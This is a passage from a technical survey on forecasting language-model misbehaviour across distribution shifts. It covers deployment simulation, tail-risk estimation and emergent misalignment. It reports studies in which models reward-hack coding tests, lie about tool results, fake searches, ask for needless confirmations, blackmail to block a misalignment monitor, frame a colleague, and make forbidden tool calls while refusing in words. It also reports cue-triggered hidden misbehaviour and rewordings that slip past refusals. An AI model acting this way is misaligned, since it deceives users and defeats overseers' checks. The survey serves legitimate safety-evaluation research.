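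*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improves the error guarantee. Suppose the best rule in a class is wrong 5% of the time and the old and new distributions are identical. $\lambda$ is then 10%, the sum of that rule's errors on the two distributions. The standard guarantee adds the best old error again, for a total of 15%. Stavropoulos instead trains the rule to satisfy *shift multiaccuracy*, which means that the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with any candidate rule is at most that candidate's old error plus a small margin. This removes the extra 5%, and a developer can check the condition without new labels. But $\lambda$ remains in the bound, and Stavropoulos notes that it generally can't be estimated without labels from the new distribution.

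He also proves that learning halfspaces to this standard when the old data is Gaussian takes at least $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ time for a broad family of algorithms that includes gradient descent. Ignoring constants, that is $10^{20}$ steps for 100 dimensions and $\epsilon=0.1$.

### Large neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) units, the running time is polynomial if the old inputs lie within a fixed distance of the origin and satisfy a further condition on their spread. For deeper networks with more general units, the running time includes a factor of roughly $2^{k\sqrt k\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon}$, where $k$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer and $t$ is the depth. For a small network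 with $k=100$ and $t=3$, this factor is about $10^{12{,}000}$ at $\epsilon=0.1$. The algorithm fits its own rule using a form of polynomial regression, so it doesn't certify a network trained in the usual way.

The older bound applies to a network of any size, but its sampling margin grows with the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of a billion, the margin stays above 100% until the developer has about 900 billion unlabelled inputs from each distribution. Abstention has a related problem. If the networks in a class can fit any labels on both samples, one of them will match $h$ on every old input and differ from it on every new one, so Rejectron would reject all the new inputs.

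One of the 2024 tests partly avoids this problem because it can check any given classifier, including a large network, against a class of simpler rules. If the test accepts, the network's error on the new data is at most its error on the old data plus $\lambda$ and a small margin. The old inputs must still have a suitable distribution, and $\lambda$ is now the error of the best simple rule. This could work when the inputs are a few medical measurements that a simple rule already handles well. No simple rule is likely to identify which of a chatbot's replies are harmful, so $\lambda$ would probably be too large for the bound to be useful.

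## Predicting a chatbot's misbehaviour from earlier users' conversations

A chatbot's developer has no useful theorem about how a new model will behave with new users, but before release the developer can run the model on conversations that people had with the old one and count how often the new one misbehaves. OpenAI does this and calls it deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

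### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave.

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
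4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. A grader model labels every reply, and the share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Write $h$ for a conversation opening, $p(h)$ for its share of the old conversations and $q(h)$ for its share after release. Let $f(h)$ be the chance that the new model's real reply is bad, and $\tilde f(h)$ the same chance in the simulation. Then

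$$\text{real rate}=\sum_h q(h)\,f(h),\qquad \text{forecast}\approx\sum_h p(h)\,\tilde f(h).$$

The two agree if $p=q$ and $\tilde f=f$. The first condition is the similarity assumption that people will use the new model much as they used the last one. An analyst who expected covariate shift would reweight the openings, but here every conversation has a weight of 1. The second condition is that the simulation is realistic.

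Because the rates are so low, a small change in use can matter a lot. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies before release. If 0.1% of messages after release are of a new kind, and the model misbehaves in 10% of its replies to those, the overall rate doubles to about 20 in 100,000.

The forecast also covers only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out users' reactions to the new model's answers. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

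### Forecasts for the GPT-5 models

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes and reconstructed those for the earlier releases afterwards.

They first tested whether the simulation could predict if each misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real user prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods cover nine kinds of misbehaviour. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where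 the prompts had produced no measurable failures in any release and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7, but this is a small sample.

Challenging prompts also don't measure how often people send such prompts, so Williams and colleagues had to fit a curve to past releases to get a rate from them. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 passed all the challenging prompts, and the curve predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

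Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and remain so from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

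This simple assumption proved hard to beat. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

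Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would do better overall than the last release's rates. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would have been if the forecast had been right, and on average the simulation did slightly worse. It did much better on lying about tools, but its loss on fabricated facts cancelled out that gain. It did better for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. So the simulation helps when a new model behaves differently from the last, though a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

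The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a release decision, and 8 of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, were too low.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence for step 3. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have discovered it before that release. They acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of what an audit can find.

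The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but OpenAI made only some of them before release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. After the corrections, the simulation's rate forecasts beat those from the challenging prompts with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers say they can't count this as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. For the forecasts registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

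### Changed conversations or a poor simulation

To find out which condition had failed, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own users' conversations, so that $p$ and $q$ matched. Any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. To isolate the effect of the change in conversations, they then compared this run with the original one on GPT-5.2's conversations.

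The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. So people's use of ChatGPT seems to have changed little enough between these releases for the similarity assumption to be reasonable.

Consecutive releases of one product, a few months apart, are a fairly easy case. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence about large changes in what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports one such change, when a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed. In the Williams study, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers now think sampling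 only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

They suspect that most of the simulation error arose because they generated replies with different software from what serves real users, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because a web page may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

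Their solution is to have a second language model make up the tool results. They tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. With these, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

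The judge is another similarity metric, and two continuations that it can't tell apart could still differ in how often the model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues also checked this, and found that GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in the simulated coding sessions were close to its rates in the real ones. They haven't shown that the same method would have corrected the calculator hacking forecast.

### Whether the model can tell

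A forecast is also unreliable if the model recognises the simulation as a test and behaves better than usual. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of traditional tests. It seemed to recognise the traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how people were overseeing it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, a similar share of simulated ones, and 0.84% to 76% of traditional tests, depending on the test.

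In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own users. A real forecast has a new model continue an older model's conversations, and the new model might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. The results for GPT-5.4 are reassuring on this point. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

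### Harms too rare for the sample

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. By the rule of three, a sample of 200,000 replies without a failure rules out only rates above about 1 in 67,000. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

An audit can rule out unknown kinds of failure only at higher rates than that. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misalignment only above a rate of about 1 in 35,000. Even this assumes that the audit finds anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

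A representative sample consists mostly of ordinary conversations, so it is good for estimating common harms but poor at detecting rare ones. Developers still need hard prompts to look for rare failures, and OpenAI reports results on such prompts for its later model GPT-6 Astra.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a refusal may still have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing something harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each test prompt and extrapolate from the highest values.

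Let $r$ be the chance that a prompt produces a harmful reply. They convert it to a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln r)$, which rises with $r$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $a$ is negative. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds has $S=1/n$, so it is

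$$Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest test scores, then substitute the much larger $n$ of deployment.

Suppose 1 test prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful reply, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. $-\ln r$ falls by a third between these two points. If the straight line continues, it falls by another third each time $n$ grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have about a 0.2% chance of producing harm, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

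The researchers tested the method by generating 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and estimating how likely Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each prompt. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

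The method adds the assumption that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, and it still needs the test prompts to come from the same distribution as the prompts users send. The experiments met the second condition because one model wrote all the prompts for a given substance from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users' prompts differ from the test prompts, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model.

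Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts are of an especially dangerous kind. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these about 87% of the time, and the line then describes only the milder prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contains some of the dangerous ones. Schwarzer and Niekum also forecast the highest chance that a reply to a toxic prompt from WildChat, a public collection of real users' chats, would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

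They also prove that two distributions of risk scores can be as close as you like in KL divergence and Wasserstein distance and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough. Both measures average over the whole distribution, so one conversation in a billion hardly affects them. A developer who finds only a small shift on these measures can't conclude that the worst failure will be about as bad as before.

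Schwarzer and Niekum try to make the forecast accurate by changing the model. They repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. A version meant to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts.

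A model can also become more predictable by misbehaving more. In one training run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore block the parts of each training update that would directly raise a risk score. They tested the trained models only on new prompts of the kinds used in training, so their method also assumes that deployment won't bring other kinds.

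### Rare replies to a single prompt

Measuring $r$ by asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, but a model can express the same harmful content in many ways.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance weights instead in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, collect its replies and have a judge model pick out the harmful ones. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 replies they can estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling of that many replies would usually find no failures. Wu and Hilton (2025) found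 in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that importance sampling over inputs worked better than extrapolation in small models.

The overlap condition applies here to replies. The estimate is reliable only if the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful reply as the original, and often enough for them to appear in the sample. If the unsafe version tends to fail in other ways, a few hundred replies may miss the original's failures. The judge also has to recognise harmful replies.

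Repeated sampling found failures that a single reply would have missed. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. Angell and colleagues then sampled 10,000 replies to each request, and 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

They also reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. They estimated the chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 at about 5 in a trillion. For the worst of the 25 versions, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone based on their gender, the estimate was 0.15%, or 300 million times as high. The smaller figure is surely imprecise, and choosing the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. A metric that compares prompts by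 meaning would rate these two as nearly identical.

A developer therefore needs estimates for many prompts. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose chance of a harmful reply is at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If 99.9% of prompts are below the threshold, there is a 63% probability that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds it. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. The formula assumes independent draws from one distribution, and their test met that assumption about as closely as a test can.

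Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that such estimates come with no guarantee. A standard tool, the Clopper-Pearson interval, bounds a failure rate at a chosen confidence level, but its lower limit is zero if testing finds no failures. Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower limit by searching possible replies word by word, starting with the partial replies most likely to turn harmful, and adding up the probabilities the model assigns to the harmful replies they find. The true chance of harm is at least this sum.

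For example, when Llama 3.2 3B was asked about the best ways to rob a bank, ordinary sampling at one setting found no harmful replies and put the chance of one between 0 and 10%. With the same amount of computation, the search proved that the chance was at least 1.3 in a million. The proof relies on the harm classifier being right and on a harmful reply staying harmful however it continues.

A lower limit can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. The method needs no similarity assumption because the limit applies to only one prompt. Given Angell and colleagues' results on rewording, extending the limit to a reworded version of the same question would be rash.

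### Who can choose and check the sample

OpenAI holds the conversations and chooses which ones to use. For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used conversations only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats and conversations with attached files. They also excluded conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and the API, which other companies use to build products. The forecasts therefore don't cover most business use or software built on the models. OpenAI also chose the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and one of its models graded the replies both before and after release.

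Outsiders can't repeat the study on the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the public WildChat dataset could replace those conversations. Its chats date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of the chats. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

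An outside auditor usually can't see a model's raw reasoning, and some kinds of misbehaviour, such as knowingly stating a falsehood, are hard to recognise without it. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

These figures are good enough for a rough outside check on OpenAI's models. They may not apply to other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Testing this would require those companies' real misbehaviour rates, and Williams and colleagues encourage other AI labs to make the comparison.

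## Language models that pass chat tests and misbehave in agent tasks

OpenAI used earlier ChatGPT conversations to forecast how a new model would behave in ChatGPT. A developer may want to go further and treat good behaviour in chat as evidence that a model will be safe as an agent, which carries out long tasks by running code and calling other software. But a model's behaviour can differ widely between chat and agent tasks, even though the two can look alike to a person because the model and the things it shouldn't do are the same. Its behaviour can also be linked across situations that seem to have nothing in common.

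### From cheating at code to sabotage

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: the model earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted, for instance by ending a program before any of the tests have run. The experiment had three stages:

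1. The researchers told the model about possible cheats, either through hints in its prompt or by training it on documents that described them.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating.
3. They gave it safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer.

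After stage 2, the model misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to associate cheating with bad character from the text it was first trained on.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that after Stage 3, misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained on some agent tasks. The 70% is a share of the earlier rate, so a model that had misbehaved in 20 of every 100 runs of such a task would still do so in as many as 14. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked completely.

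The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the training is less likely to link cheating with bad behaviour in general. In Anthropic's experiments this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, and the company has begun to use it in training Claude. A simpler version, in which researchers added the permission to records of past cheating and then trained a model to imitate them, did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, especially on agent tasks.

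Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat scored higher on misalignment, averaged over ten measures. Inoculation prompting prevented nearly all of the increase, as did patching the environment to make cheating impossible.

They then tried to teach the same message in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in software. When questioned, the model approved of reward hacking, and it continued to do so under hostile prompts and in debate. In conversation, it appeared to hold the belief that had protected the inoculated models, but when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents (0.37 to 0.55 on the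 combined score, compared with 0.25 to 0.36).

The UK AI Security Institute's replication produced less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained several open models to cheat, then tested them with short chat questions and in workplace scenarios. In one scenario, the model learned that its employer was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it could use blackmail to block the system. In another, it worked as a trading assistant whose role would expand if it framed a human colleague for breaking the rules. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses in some of the worst runs.

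| Model, and how it learned of the cheats | Short chat questions | Blocking the monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents and hints | 4.4 | 3.0 | 71.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 2.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, hints | 1.3 | 18.0 | 4.0 |

The models would have shown some of this misbehaviour without learning to cheat, so cheating didn't cause all of the 71%. The figures still illustrate how little one test can reveal about another. Chat scores barely differ between models that behaved very differently in the workplace scenarios. Results in one workplace scenario don't predict results in the other either, so a set of chat tests plus a single agent task would have missed the worst behaviour of at least one of these models.

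### The same request with and without tools

The gap also appears in models that nobody has deliberately trained to cheat. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a matching version in which the model could call tools, for example to place trades or change grades. They used fixed rules to decide whether a call was unsafe, for instance because it skipped a required approval.

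Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the requests in chat. Once it had tools, it made an unsafe call on 52% of the requests it had refused. Llama 3.1 70B refused about as often in chat (76%) but made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, 10%, mostly because it rarely used its tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

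The tool version of each request named specific tools, so the two versions differed in wording as well as in tool access. Gupta and colleagues therefore can't attribute the gap to the tools alone. This hardly matters for a developer who wants to extend a chat result to an agent, since real agent tasks also differ from chat in both ways.

A model sometimes refuses a request in its final message after already trying to carry out the forbidden action in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested for this in six models at or near the frontier in February 2026. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had attempted the forbidden action in 211 of the 266 runs that ended in a refusal (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%.

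Some of these models may have identified the request as one to refuse only after opening the data, which would be less sinister than saying one thing while doing another. But the data would already be exposed, and a test that scored only the final message would have rated the run as safe.

A few sentences in the system prompt also changed the results a great deal. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs when the prompt encouraged tool use and in 73% when it urged caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 74% to 95%. A test with one system prompt is therefore weak evidence about the same model in a product that uses a different one.

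### Insecure code and unrelated questions

By contrast, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training language models to write insecure code also made them give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them a little further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without a warning. The fine-tuned models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. A request for a Python function and a question about how to make money quickly are far apart in topic, but changing the model's response to one changed its response to the other.

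*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching. The code in the teaching examples was equally insecure, but the assistant had an innocent reason to write it, so the security holes alone were not enough to cause the effect.

Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in many models and with many kinds of data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the reported rate depends on the data, the model and the training method. It also argues that measurements should exclude harmful answers on the training topic and bad answers caused by a loss of capability. Some fine-tuning has narrower effects. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on well-behaved examples about privacy or safety caused misbehaviour mostly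 on questions about the same subject.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) investigated what might predict the spread of misalignment better than topic does. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from that combination, then tested it on all 12.

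Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. For example, misalignment in medical tutoring would tend to spread more to financial tutoring than to critiques of medical texts. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user directly what to do. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial language where they could control how similar the topics and tasks were. A metric that grouped prompts mainly by topic would therefore wrongly predict more spread between prompts with the same topic than between prompts with the same task.

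The task doesn't fully explain when a model misbehaves, because prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. An open question about a risky investment leaves far more room than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics.

### Cues that bring the misbehaviour back

Developers usually mix bad training data with a lot of good data, if only by accident. Dubiński and colleagues found that this can hide emergent misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions. When they added a system prompt to format answers as Python strings, the rate on the same questions rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with that prompt was still 22%.

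The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

Some cues are much harder to foresee. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching the biography of Adolf Hitler, and added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. They also did so at substantial rates when the system prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". This instruction is the reverse of the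 inoculation prompt but shares most of its words, which was apparently enough to trigger the behavior. The effect varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower set of cues.

This is a reason for caution about the 75 to 90% reduction at Anthropic, because MacDiarmid and colleagues measured it without the inoculation prompt. But Dubiński and colleagues think Anthropic's method may leave less hidden misbehaviour than theirs did, because Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning. Both features helped in Dubiński and colleagues' smaller experiments. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's cut the misbehaviour rate under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% with written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without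 it.

Further training on good examples also helps. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, GPT-4o's rate with the Python cue fell to 0.41%, but this was still about ten times its rate without the cue. To find the remaining misbehavior, a tester has to know or guess what the bad training data looked like.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, tested whether similarity is a reliable guide to how a model will respond to two versions of the same request. They started with 97 harmful requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both refused more than 95% of them. A program then reworded the requests by swapping in synonyms, adding or removing adjectives and adverbs, paraphrasing, changing "I" to "a person" or the reverse, or replacing one social group with another. For instance, a request about how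 to filter out job applicants by gender became one about how to "quietly" filter them out.

To keep the meaning constant, the program compared the embeddings of each rewording and its original. Embeddings are the lists of numbers also used in the shutdown theorem for language models. The program discarded any rewording with a similarity below 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. It skipped this check when it replaced a social group, since that replacement is meant to change the embedding. The final set contained 1,836 rewordings.

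Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with a rewording. Three researchers then read every case:

| Judgement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rewording no longer had the original's harmful intent | 159 |
| Unclear, or the three did not agree | 65 |
| The rewording kept the intent | 88 |
| It kept the intent and the model really complied | 19 |

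The last row is a subset of the row above it. The 19 confirmed failures came from 11 (6.6%) of the 167 combinations of model and request that could have produced a failure. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against Black people but listed slurs against Asian Americans, and it did so again in four repeat runs.

Roughly 0.6% of all the rewordings of refused requests (about 3,400 across the two models) led to confirmed failures, so refusal is fairly stable by that measure. But the researchers checked only the cases the classifiers flagged, and they ran each rewording once unless it was flagged, so they would usually miss a harmful reply that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues estimated such small chances directly and found that rewording could change them by several orders of magnitude.

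The results are worse for the embedding check than for the models. In a sample of 150 rewordings, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the flagged cases. This difference makes sense, because a model should comply when a request is no longer harmful. Replacing a social group accounts for 100 of the 312 flagged cases, so at least 59 of the 159 rewordings that lost the intent had passed the embedding check. A similarity metric can therefore be right about most pairs of prompts and wrong about most of the pairs where behaviour changes, which are the ones a safety tester cares about.

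### Predicting answers from stored ones

A more direct way to test a metric is to use it for prediction. Thee Ho, working in a research mentorship programme, asked several language models whether they would say statements that expressed traits such as agreeableness, political views or a taste for risk. To predict a model's answer to one statement, Ho found the statements with the most similar embeddings and averaged the model's stored answers to them, weighting the closer ones more heavily.

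Ho reports how well the predictions correlate with the real answers, but not what percentage of them were correct. The correlation was above 0.85 for some models and traits and below 0.7 for others. It fell by about 0.2 when the method could use only statements with a similarity below 0.8. The predictions were still useful, and for all but one model they beat predictions based on other models' answers.

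The method failed when Ho put the words "Hitler mode:" in front of each question, because most of the models changed their answers sharply and their stored answers to the ordinary questions predicted the new ones poorly. The average similarity to the nearest stored question fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, which gave some warning. But the answers about some traits hardly changed and remained predictable, so a low similarity did not always mean a wrong prediction. These were also older models answering yes-or-no questions, and predicting such answers is very different from predicting what an agent will do over hundreds of steps.

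Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a better metric inside the model. They recorded its internal activations as it read test questions, before any harmful fine-tuning, and used them to predict how harmful its answers to each question would be after the fine-tuning. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation. A developer could use them to decide which questions to test first. Some of the remaining variation must depend on the training data, since different data led to different patterns of misbehaviour.

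Gupta and colleagues tried a similar approach for tool use. They found a direction in each model's activations that separated harmful requests from harmless ones in chat, and measured how strongly a request activated it. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available. In pairs of runs where only one included an unsafe call, the signal was lower in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Measuring the signal could therefore help monitor an agent, but its weakening doesn't fully explain the failures. When the researchers restored the signal to its level in chat, four of the five models still made 66% to 87% of their unsafe calls.

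### Measurable shifts as stand-ins

All of these tests compare a prediction with an outcome that someone can check. But if a model becomes much more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to judge whether its answers are honest. The GENIES benchmark (2023), short for "generalization analogies", tests easier versions of this problem. For example, developers might train a model to follow instructions that a ten-year-old could check, then test it on instructions that only someone with a PhD could check. People can grade both sets of results, so they can see whether the good behaviour carried over.

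The argument from such a test to the case that matters has an extra step:

1. A training method makes good behaviour carry over from easy questions to hard ones that experts can grade.
2. The shift from questions that experts can grade to questions that nobody can grade resembles that shift in whatever determines whether the method works.
3. So the method will make good behaviour carry over to questions that nobody can grade.

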